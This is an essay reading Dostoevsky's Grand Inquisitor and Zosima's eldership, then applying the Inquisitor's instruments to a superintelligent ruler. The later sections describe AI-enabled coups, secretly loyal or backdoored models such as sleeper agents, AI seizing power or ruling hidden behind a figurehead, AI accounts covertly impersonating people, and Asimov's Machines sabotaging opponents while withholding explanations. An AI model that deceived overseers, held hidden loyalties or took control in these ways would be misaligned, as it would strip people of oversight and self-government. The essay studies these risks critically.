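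Zosima's teaching in Book VI helps distinguish the two promises. A "champion of freedom" once told Zosima that he had been so wretched without tobacco in prison that he almost betrayed his cause to get some. Zosima thinks that a man with so many needs is a slave to them, and that obedience, fasting and prayer can free him. If he is right, a novice who has learned to want little is harder to control with bread. The Inquisitor's subjects do not gain this protection, because he permits their sins and wants them to remain weak.

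First Things' *Ivan Karamazov's Mistake* argues that Western readers misjudge the chapter because they share Ivan's idea of freedom. It claims that the freedom represented by Ivan's Christ was an abomination to Dostoevsky. The passage on elders gives this some support, since the narrator speaks respectfully of men who find freedom through obedience. But "abomination" is too strong, because Dostoevsky's letter to Lyubimov lists the overthrow of freedom of conscience among the evils to which denying God leads. He must therefore have valued people's freedom to judge for themselves.

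The narrator is open about how far an elder's power can go. He tells of a monk who loved Mount Athos, the monastic peninsula in Greece, but whose elder ordered him to leave it and go first to Jerusalem and then to Siberia. The monk begged the Patriarch of Constantinople, the most senior bishop in the Orthodox Church, to release him. The Patriarch replied that nobody on earth could do so except the elder.

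In an older legend, a novice disobeyed his elder in Syria, went to Egypt and died there as a martyr. At his funeral his coffin flew out of the church three times, and he could be buried only after the elder forgave him. The narrator calls this only a legend, but Alyosha believes it.

The narrator says that elders have in certain cases "unbounded and inexplicable authority", and that many monasteries resisted them for this reason. He calls the practice a two-edged weapon because it may lead a person to humility and self-control, or to "the most Satanic pride" and so to bondage. Dostoevsky places this warning about an Orthodox institution long before the Inquisitor appears.

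### A saint's body decays

Zosima dies at the end of Book VI, and as Book VII opens the monks and the town expect a miracle. According to tradition, the bodies of two holy men of the monastery did not decay in their coffins, and people bring sick children to the hermitage, believing that Zosima's remains will heal them. Father Païssy, the learned monk who reads the Gospel over the coffin, scolds the others for their impatience, although he secretly has much the same hope. When someone suggests opening a window, nobody answers, because they think it absurd that such a saint's body could rot.

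By three o'clock that afternoon the smell from Zosima's body is unmistakable. Other holy monks had decayed without scandal, but Zosima's enemies announce that God has judged him. They argue that his dried-up little body had so little flesh to decay that a smell within a day must be "in excess of nature" and therefore a sign. Father Iosif, the librarian, objects that monks on Athos pay little attention to the smell and look instead at the colour of the bones years later, taking yellow as a mark of holiness and black as the opposite, but the others dismiss this as pedantry.

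The monks take the smell of Zosima's body as proof that he was not a saint, just as they would have taken a sweet fragrance as proof that he was. Such signs prove little, because they have nothing to do with what he taught. Soon the monks are complaining that he ate cherry jam with his tea and taught that life is a joy. His admirers, though in the majority, fall silent. The narrator says that Zosima had won people over more by love than by miracles, yet he loses much of his standing within hours when one expected miracle does not happen.

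The crowd then turns to another saint. Father Ferapont, a fierce ascetic who wears irons under his gown, bursts in to drive devils out of the room. He is outraged that Zosima once gave medicine to a monk who was seeing evil spirits, although Zosima had first advised prayer and fasting. Outside, Ferapont shouts that Christ has conquered the setting sun and falls to the ground sobbing. People rush to him, and some cry out that he is the true saint and should be the elder, though he has healed nobody and explained nothing. This is the novel's closest match to the Inquisitor's claim that people deprived of one miracle will find another.

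Father Païssy answers Ferapont with mystery and authority, much as the Inquisitor would, though readers are likely to sympathise with Païssy. He says that the smell may be a sign that none of them can understand and that God must judge, not man. He then ends the argument with an order, "Go away, Father, I command you!"

### How Alyosha recovers

Alyosha takes the disgrace very hard and walks out of the hermitage without asking for permission or a blessing. The narrator admits that Alyosha grieved entirely because the body had decayed instead of working miracles, then insists that he needed no miracles and was longing for justice. The two statements seem to conflict, but they fit together if Alyosha wanted the best man he knew to be honoured as he deserved, and had learned from everyone around him to expect that honour to be a miracle.

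Alyosha's complaint is therefore close to Ivan's, and he repeats his brother's words about not accepting God's world. But the narrator says that Alyosha never stops believing in God, even at the worst moment of his life. This contradicts the Inquisitor's claim that people who give up miracles also give up God.

Rakitin, a divinity student, then takes Alyosha to visit Grushenka, a young woman with a bad reputation, hoping to see him give in to temptation. Instead, Grushenka and Alyosha are kind to each other. When Alyosha returns to the coffin that night, he notices that someone has opened the window and realises that the smell must have grown worse, but he no longer minds. He feels joy as he kneels to pray.

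The vision comes only after this, when Païssy is reading John's account of the wedding at Cana, where Jesus turns water into wine, and Alyosha dozes off listening. In his dream the room widens into the wedding feast, and Zosima gets up from the table, takes him by the hand and invites him to join the guests. Zosima says he is there because he once gave an onion to a beggar, and that Alyosha gave one too that day, to a hungry woman, meaning Alyosha's kindness to Grushenka. Alyosha wakes, goes out under the stars, and throws himself down to kiss the earth, weeping.

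In the chapter on elders, the narrator says that for a realist, as he considers Alyosha to be, faith does not spring from the miracle "but the miracle from faith". He gives the example of the apostle Thomas, who said he would believe in the resurrection only when he saw Jesus, but who, the narrator thinks, believed because he wanted to. Alyosha's evening follows the same order, since kindness restores him before the vision comes, and a miracle that depends on faith in this way would be useless for winning over a crowd of doubters.

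Alyosha also interprets the wedding in a way that does not suit the Inquisitor. As he listens, he reflects that Jesus worked his first miracle to add to the happiness of some very poor people who had run out of wine. Cassedy reads this reflection as Alyosha's answer to Ivan. If the miracle served people's joy, its purpose was not to repair their lack of faith.

The verses that Païssy reads offer some support. The man in charge of the feast tastes the wine and compliments the bridegroom, without knowing where it came from. Only the servants know. The wine is a material gift as well as a miracle, so Jesus could have used it as the Inquisitor would use bread, to gain obedience. But a ruler who wanted obedience in return would have made sure the guests knew who had provided the wine.

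### What Zosima finds in Job

Zosima's example of mystery is the story of Job, which he first heard in church when he was eight. God boasts to the devil about his servant Job and then lets the devil take Job's children, cattle and health. Job still blesses God's name, and God later gives him new wealth and other children.

Zosima repeats the mockers' question of how God could hand over Job, his most beloved saint, merely to boast to the devil. He leaves it unanswered and says that "the greatness of it lies just in the fact that it is a mystery", in which a passing earthly event touches eternal truth. He then asks how Job could love his new children when the first ones were dead, and answers that Job could, because old grief gradually turns into quiet joy.

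This is true of many grieving parents, but it does not answer Ivan's objection. Ivan complained on behalf of the child who suffers, and Job's later joy does nothing for his children who died. Zosima also leaves out most of the Book of Job, moving almost straight from Job blessing God to Job's new family. In the part he skips, Job curses the day he was born and demands that God explain himself, while his friends defend God. God then rebukes the friends and says that Job has spoken rightly.

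Still, Zosima does not use mystery to make people obey him. Bruce Ward (1986), in *Dostoyevsky's Critique of the West*, explains that the Inquisitor wants people to regard the question of what is good as a mystery, to be believed rather than known. The Inquisitor wants them to follow a mystery even against their conscience. Zosima's mystery is about why God allows suffering, and he leaves people's knowledge of right and wrong alone. He says that much in human nature is beyond our understanding, but warns his listeners not to use this to justify anything, because God "asks of you what you can comprehend and not what you cannot".

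Zosima also wants ordinary people to hear the Bible. He tells village priests to invite peasants into their cottages for an hour a week and read it to them, stopping only to explain unfamiliar words. He is sure they will understand everything. The Inquisitor's rulers could hardly allow this, since their power depends on hiding what they really believe.

### Telling the two uses apart

The literary scholar Roger L. Cox discussed the novel in *Between Earth and Heaven* (1969), a study of Christian tragedy in Shakespeare and Dostoevsky. Later critics report him as arguing that the Inquisitor offers magic, mystification and tyranny rather than genuine miracle, mystery and authority. On this reading, Dostoevsky could condemn the Inquisitor and still revere genuine miracle, mystery and authority.

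Cynthia Bily (2000), in an essay for students, similarly says that Christ shows the Inquisitor all three powers in their true form. She sees miracle in his raising of the child, mystery in his silence, and authority in the way he kisses the old man and leaves. The miracle is clear, but the authority is doubtful, because Christ gives no orders in the cell and leaves only after the Inquisitor has opened the door.

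Cox's distinction fits the speech well. The Inquisitor hands back people's own bread, hides a secret behind his doctrine and burns those who disagree. But the distinction does not help anyone decide whether a particular leader is offering miracle or magic. Ferapont's admirers would have said that he offered miracle, and some of the monks already thought that the elders were tyrants. The scenes with Zosima suggest differences that are easier to look for.

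| | The Inquisitor's subjects | The monk sent away from Athos | Alyosha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he choose to submit? | Only without knowing whom the Church serves | Yes | Yes, and he took on no binding duty |
| Can he leave? | No, the Church burns heretics | Only if his elder releases him | Yes |
| Does the leader believe what he teaches? | No | The narrator does not say | Yes |
| Does the follower's judgement grow? | No, he stays like a child | The narrator does not say | Yes, according to the narrator |

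Alyosha fares well in every row, but he is an exception. The narrator stresses that he could go wherever he pleased and wore monastic dress only because he wanted to. The monk from Athos chose to submit, but he could not have known that his choice would send him to Siberia, and only the elder who gave the order could release him from it. A choice that a person can never take back protects him very little from a bad elder.

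An elder has no army, so he cannot stop a monk from walking away. But he can refuse to forgive him, and a believer who has heard about the flying coffin may fear that more than hunger. The elder's leverage, like the ruler's, comes from what he can withhold, and a believer values forgiveness more than any amount of bread.

Sincerity is no better a safeguard. Zosima believes what he teaches and the Inquisitor does not, but their followers cannot know what either man thinks. Ferapont seems sincere about his devils, yet he would make a terrible elder. Even Païssy, whom the narrator clearly respects, hopes for a miracle while telling the other monks not to expect one.

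The most promising test is whether a follower's judgement grows. It is stricter than Raz's test, which requires only that people do better by obeying. Zosima tells Alyosha to leave the monastery and live in the world, and Alyosha goes three days after the vision. The Inquisitor would never send anyone away to manage without him. The narrator says that the shock of Zosima's decaying body strengthened Alyosha's mind for the rest of his life, so the failure of the miracle may have done him more good than the miracle would have.

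However, Alyosha leaves because his elder told him to, so his departure is also an act of obedience. The test also comes too late to warn anyone, because a novice expects his freedom after a lifetime of submission. By then he may no longer have the judgement to notice that he hasn't gained it.

### Does Dostoevsky ever answer the Inquisitor?

A sceptical reader could say that Dostoevsky accepts the Inquisitor's account of human nature and merely puts a kinder man in charge. The Inquisitor says that people crave someone to worship, someone to keep their conscience, and a way to unite mankind. In the chapter on elders, Alyosha watches peasants weep and kiss Zosima's feet, and understands that for a humble soul worn out by toil and injustice "it was the greatest need and comfort" to find someone holy to fall down before. Zosima also keeps his followers' consciences, and he predicts that the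 people will overcome the atheist and that Russia will be "one and orthodox".

The vision of Cana can support the same complaint. As Alyosha lies on the ground afterwards, he feels that some idea has seized "the sovereignty of his mind" for ever. For the rest of his life he believes that someone visited his soul that night. The Inquisitor said that miracle could hold the conscience captive for ever, and a hostile critic could say that this has happened to Alyosha.

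Cassedy criticizes both sides of the debate. He says Ivan's attack rests on false assumptions about Christian faith, and that miracle and mystery are more or less the same thing in Zosima's "spongy idealism." This description of Zosima fits the passage on Job, where he celebrates what he cannot explain. But it leaves out his advice to the village priests and his warning that what people cannot understand justifies nothing. Both set limits on mystery that the Inquisitor could not accept.

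The complaint about the cravings is harder to dismiss, because Zosima and the Inquisitor agree on much of what people want. But they disagree about what people can become. The Inquisitor needs the weak to stay weak, whereas Zosima expects even uneducated peasants to understand the Bible and tells masters to treat a servant so that he is "freer in spirit than if he were not a servant".

The Inquisitor and Zosima also differ over guilt. The Inquisitor's rulers promise to take the punishment for other people's sins, while Zosima tells each listener to make himself responsible for the sins of all. A listener who accepts this cannot pass his own guilt to a ruler. But Zosima also praises obedience as the monk's way to freedom, and he never explains how a novice who has handed his will to an elder can take responsibility for what the elder tells him to do.

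## What could a superintelligent ruler command, openly or in secret?

The Inquisitor asks who can rule people if not the one "who holds their conscience and their bread in his hands". No human ruler has ever fully held both, but a superintelligent ruler might come closer. Such a ruler would have decisive power over a society, and could be either an AI far more capable than any human or the people who control one.

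### How the instruments support one another

Each instrument has a weakness that another can cover. Bread alone cannot keep people loyal if a rival wins their consciences, so the Inquisitor adds miracle, mystery and authority. A miracle attracts followers quickly but gives them no instructions, and its effect fades unless the ruler repeats it. Authority can outlast the miracle and lets the ruler tell people what to do. Mystery works mainly on people who already respect the speaker, and a ruler can earn that respect with food or wonders. When an expected miracle fails, an appeal to mystery can excuse the failure, as Father Païssy's did after Zosima's death.

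The combination is less secure than it looks, because most of it depends on one secret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each instrument alone would fail to hold a certain woman 30 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together only 0.8 percent of the time. Now add a 10 percent chance that she finds out whom the rulers really serve. She would stop believing their teaching, respecting their office and admiring their wonders, so only bread would be left. The chance that nothing holds her becomes

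0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.037,

which is more than four times as high.

The instruments can also interfere with each other. A ruler who gives people enough bread to become independent loses his hold on them, as seems to have happened with the Ugandan grants. A ruler who burns heretics weakens his own authority, by Arendt's reasoning.

### What the Inquisitor cannot do alone

The Inquisitor depends on many people he barely mentions. Labourers make the bread, guards arrest Christ for him, and he expects the crowd to heap coals on the fire. A hundred thousand rulers must keep the secret. There must also be no rival Church for an unhappy subject to join.

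The Inquisitor's hundred thousand rulers are too few to govern "thousands of millions" of people and answer everyone who confesses, as he promises they will. With two billion subjects, each ruler would be responsible for 20,000. If each subject confessed for fifteen minutes once a year, the ruler would spend almost fourteen hours a day listening. The Inquisitor would therefore need many ordinary priests who did not know the secret, and some of them might give answers he disliked. An AI could hear all two billion people whenever they wanted to talk, remember what each had said, and give them whatever answers its controllers chose.

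| What the Inquisitor's rule needs | Could an AI supply it? |
|---|---|
| Confessors | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Rulers who keep the secret | Mostly, since copies of one system could run the offices |
| Labourers who make the bread | Only when machines can do most physical work |
| Guards and executioners | Only with enough robots or armed drones; until then, people must make the arrests |
| No rival Church | Not just by being clever: someone must outlaw, outcompete or destroy the rivals |
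| A belief that the ruler is entitled to obedience | No: an AI can encourage this belief, but the people themselves have to hold it |

Replacing the hundred thousand rulers would make the secret much safer. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) studied three exposed conspiracies and estimated how likely each participant was to reveal them. His most cautious figure was about four in a million per year. At that rate, a hundred thousand people would have only a 2 percent chance of keeping a secret for ten years, while a hundred people would have a 99.6 percent chance. The estimate is rough and leaves out conspiracies that nobody exposed. Even if a defector in Seville revealed the secret, people might not believe him.

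Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue more generally in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace people who might refuse with systems that would not. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful capabilities, such as planning and cyberattack.

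In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Plotters could take over an existing army through its AI systems, a private group could build an armed force of its own, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The Inquisitor's method is closest to the last, since he holds a recognised office and the king and court attend his burnings.

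A ruler whose guards and bakers were loyal machines could ignore most people's consciences, and so would also have less need of the three powers. AI could therefore make the Inquisitor's instruments stronger while giving a selfish ruler less reason to use them. The Inquisitor would still want to control people's consciences, because he thinks deciding for themselves makes people miserable.

### Secret loyalties

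A secretly loyal AI would work much like the Inquisitor's Church, which serves the devil while speaking in Christ's name. The head of an AI company might train a model to appear to serve its users and the law while advancing his own interests. If governments and armies then adopted it, he would have agents throughout them. Later models could inherit the loyalty if the first one helped to build them.

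Researchers have shown that a model can hide simpler things. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The trigger was crude, and the researchers had planted it themselves. A model would need far more skill to judge for itself when to help its secret master without giving him away.

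Inspection can uncover such secrets, at least in a test. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary user would, failed. The Inquisitor's subjects and a government that buys an AI service without the right to inspect it are both in the fourth team's position. Davidson and his colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI systems helping with coups, and shared access to the strongest systems.

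### Is the AI ruling, or its owner?

A person who rules through an AI will grow old, may quarrel with his allies, and needs a successor. An AI that rules for itself could run many copies of itself and need not die. Their subjects might find it hard to tell which kind of ruler they had, because in either case the same AI would answer their questions and the same system would pay them.

The owner might not know either. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup will probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its users' wishes, to seize power for itself. This seems right, because they would have to give the AI control of weapons or institutions and remove any safeguard that made it refuse illegal orders. The comment adds that it would be a hopeful sign if the AI took over a country and then handed power to the person who gave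 the order, because this would be some evidence that it does what it is told. But an AI that wanted power might do the same if it expected to gain more by waiting.

The Inquisitor talks as if he and his fellow rulers were using the devil's advice for the good of mankind, but he never asks what the devil gets out of it. A man who ruled by following an AI's advice, because no human could match it, would have as little idea whether he was using the AI or it was using him.

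### Open and hidden rulers

A miracle wins followers for a ruler only if they know who performed it. If an AI found a cure for a disease and a hospital announced it, patients would thank the hospital. If people don't know who provides their food, the provider earns no gratitude and can't use the threat of losing it to make them obey. In the earlier leverage illustration, a woman who does not know she has a ruler puts her chance of being cut off for disobeying him at zero.

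| Instrument | A ruler people know about | A ruler nobody knows about |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | Can win gratitude and threaten to stop providing | Can change what people get, but wins no thanks and makes no threats |
| Miracle | Wins admirers | Somebody else gets the credit |
| Mystery | Can preach a doctrine and also keep a secret | Can only keep a secret |
| Authority | Can give orders in its own name | Has none of its own |
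| Main danger to the ruler | People know whom to resist | Somebody finds out |

A hidden ruler can escape most of these limits by governing in somebody else's name. The Inquisitor is partly hidden, since everyone in Seville knows he gives the orders but nobody knows whom he serves. He borrows Christ's authority, which no cardinal could have created for himself. An AI could similarly work through a president who read out its speeches and signed its decrees. Citizens would obey the president, so the AI would need to win over only him.

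Ruling in someone else's name limits what a ruler can do. The Inquisitor has to keep promising heaven, because a Church that never mentioned it would no longer sound like Christ's. The person whose name is used may also come back, as Christ does. A living president could change his mind and denounce the adviser ruling in his name, so it is safer to invoke a long-dead founder or an old constitution. But anyone can read a constitution and complain that the government is breaking it.

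An AI can already pose easily as someone it is not, and it can lie to many more people at once than a human could. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for several months on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts claimed to be people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish it. In their draft, they reported that the accounts had changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters usually did.

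A text can also lend an AI its authority. *The Perfect Mirror*, an essay in the Christian magazine *Comment*, describes its writer asking a chatbot for advice based on scripture and the teachings of the early desert monks. The writer called the advice "the best counsel I have ever received". The chatbot occasionally told the writer to stop relying on it and talk to a wife and a spiritual director, which put the writer at ease, and the conversations continued. This is one person's experience, and the advice may well have been excellent. But the chatbot did not need to claim any authority of its own because it drew on the Bible's, and its modesty made it easier to trust. The Inquisitor shows no such modesty and tells people to bring him every secret.

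### Asimov's quiet Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a mostly hidden ruler in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*. In 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines manage the world's economy. Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026) says they have ended famine, shortages and unemployment, and that the world government trusts them. They must obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm.

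Small things then start to go wrong. A steel company makes too much steel, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a food plant in China lays off workers. Some people lose their jobs because the Machines gave out bad information, according to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that these troubles involve members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects them of sabotage and wants to ban the Society.

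According to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, no purely human check of the Machines is possible, because people designed them with the help of earlier computers, which still earlier ones had helped to design. When Byerley asks the Machines what is wrong, they reply, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells Byerley that the Machines are not making mistakes. They know which managers will ignore their advice, allow for it, and arrange small losses that move the Society's members out of positions where they could do damage. They have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and because humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves first. They will not explain because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley is horrified that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers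 that it never had one, since it was always at the mercy of wars, weather and economic forces it did not understand.

The Machines provide bread openly but govern in secret, using Byerley's government as their public face. An earlier story, "Evidence", leaves open whether Byerley himself is a robot passing as a man. The Machines hardly use miracle. People are used to them, and nobody in this story is in awe of them.

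The Machines' opponents do not know that anyone is punishing them, so the punishments cannot frighten them or anybody else into obeying. The punishments work only by putting people where their disobedience does not matter. This is practical against a small society of opponents, but if half of all managers disobeyed, the Machines would have to disrupt so much of the economy that everyone would notice.

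Byerley comes close to the truth by comparing cases, and a real government could do the same. Suppose 1 percent of managers lose their jobs in a typical year. Among 200 managers in an opposition group, about two should lose theirs. If twenty do, something is wrong, even if each dismissal has a plausible excuse. But the government would need employment records that the ruler had not supplied or altered.

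Calvin shows as little doubt about the Machines as the Inquisitor shows about the devil. She infers from the First Law that they mean well, and the law holds in the story because Asimov wrote it that way. Outside fiction, nobody knows how to build such a law into an AI and be sure that it will hold. Even if the Machines do mean well, they have taken a decision away from everyone without asking. The Inquisitor would approve of that, though perhaps not of Calvin telling Byerley the secret.

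### Who has compared AI to the Inquisitor?

Several writers have linked AI to Dostoevsky or to this chapter, but they focus on different instruments. An essay published in Brazil in August, *Inteligência artificial, Dostoiévski e o medo muito humano da liberdade* (Hunt, 2026), connects AI in its title with "the very human fear of freedom", the Inquisitor's main premise about people.

Faith & Reason Institute's *Not About AI*, a column published on the website The Catholic Thing in June 2026, uses the chapter to comment on AI. It opens by saying that much is already being written about AI and the right Catholic response, so it will discuss something else. It retells the Inquisitor's speech as the bargain that totalitarians usually offer, in which people give up freedom for comfort and safety. The only direct hint about AI comes near the end, where the column describes people who love earthly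 comforts and would eagerly accept technologies or political systems that erase their freedom. It concludes that this is "not a new choice".

The column is right that the bargain is old, but calling it a choice makes it sound fairer than it is. The Inquisitor deceives his subjects about its terms, and Byerley's citizens do not know they have made one. The column also says that true happiness lies in union with God, so a reader who does not believe this needs another reason to turn down the comfort.

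*…our limitations are what make us human*, an essay on the post calvin, a blog by young graduates of a Christian university, suggests that AI may be "a new iteration of the Grand Inquisitor", a benevolent sort of dictator that people have built for themselves, modelled on their idea of a perfect provider. The argument is mostly about bread, and the essay asks what would be left for people to do. The Inquisitor's work and innocent games would not satisfy its author, whose main objection is that people need to struggle.

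Bell (2025), in *ASEEES 2025*, reports an argument by the Slavic scholar Eric Naiman that Dostoevsky demands "absolute individual responsibility" from anyone who wants to avoid being an accomplice to another's evil. Naiman concluded that to use ChatGPT is to burn Christ at the stake. This puts the user in the crowd that would bring coals to the fire. The judgement is absurd when applied to someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email. It makes more sense for someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave her husband and then says the decision was not hers.

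Bell herself is more interested in who owns the technology. She points out that a chatbot's language seems to belong to everyone, but companies own the system and built it from other people's writing. Of these comparisons, hers is the most informative about power, because a company that can change what the chatbot says is in a better position to rule than the chatbot's users.

### Would rivals prevent a monopoly?

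The Inquisitor's rule depends on people having no other Church to join, but so far no company or country has a monopoly on powerful AI. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model will probably spread to its competitors and eventually to open models, which anyone can download. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A ruler with a lead that short would have to act quickly or find a way to stop competitors from catching up.

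Rival AI systems would help people much as a second experimenter helped Milgram's volunteers. Someone who received a suspicious order from one AI could ask another about it, though this would help little if both had the same secret loyalty.

The spread of powerful AI is also dangerous. The same post points out that as more people get these abilities, fewer of them are needed to disrupt a country's politics. A small group might not have to overpower the state if it could disable the right computers at the right moment. So although open models may make it harder for one ruler to keep a monopoly, they may also make it easier for someone to try to set one up. Even people with the same model as the government would be at a disadvantage if they had fewer computers to run it on.

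A ruler does not need a worldwide monopoly, either. Sixteenth-century Europe had several rival Churches, and the Spanish Inquisition kept them out of Spain by burning Protestants and banning books. In 1559 Philip II also forbade his Castilian subjects to study at most foreign universities. A modern state could block foreign AI services and punish people for keeping a model at home. People would still smuggle in some models, as they once smuggled books, but a ruler can stay in power despite some smuggling.

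### Would people trust an AI enough to let it rule?

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an opinion essay in Compact, notes that Chinese opinion is considerably more favourable. It attributes the difference to history, arguing that Americans distrust AI because they have long experience of liberty and still value it.

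This would count against the Inquisitor's view if it were true, since it would mean that people who have been free learn to value freedom. But there are other explanations. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57 percent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. India, a democracy for most of the years since 1947, was among the most trusting countries. People in poorer countries may expect to gain more from the technology.

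Distrust does not keep people from using AI. In the same survey, 66 percent said they used it regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Distrust probably protects people best against an AI that openly asks to rule them. It protects them much less against one that works through a president they voted for. People who show their distrust openly also take a risk, as Asimov's Society for Humanity did, because the ruler can easily identify them.

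### Could it do without the instruments?

An AI that can talk to everyone at once might not need authority, because persuading people afresh each time would be hardly any trouble.

Experiments show that AI can change people's political opinions in conversation. In the largest, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The version they had optimised most for persuasion moved people's views by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among those who were initially opposed. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little. Giving people many factual claims worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

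People are harder to move on subjects they know well. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election. Models arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a similar scale. In later elections in Canada and Poland, where voters had probably heard fewer of the arguments, the models moved opponents about 10 points.

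A superintelligent ruler may be able to argue its case about as well openly as in secret, at least to people willing to read it. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the arguments, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments shifted participants' views by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change the size of the shift.

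None of this comes close to capturing a conscience. The participants agreed to take part, usually heard only one side, and changed an opinion without having to act on it. Newer models may be more persuasive, but rivals would have them too. Persuasion also lets people judge the argument for themselves, which the Inquisitor wants to avoid. But if the AI wins with false claims that nobody has time to check, its listeners can't really judge the argument, and the result is close to mystery.

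A ruler with enough force could rule without winning people's consciences. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard describes a novel in which every human being wakes up alone in a room. An AI tells them it has rebuilt the planet to separate them forever, for their own protection. It then creates a world for each person based on that person's desires.

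This AI is completely open about what it has done, and it provides everything, but it has no use for gratitude or obedience. The people cannot harm it or each other, so it doesn't matter to the AI whether they agree. It doesn't need to unite mankind, as the Inquisitor wanted to, because people who can never meet cannot fight. They can even keep their freedom of conscience, since nothing they decide will affect anyone else.
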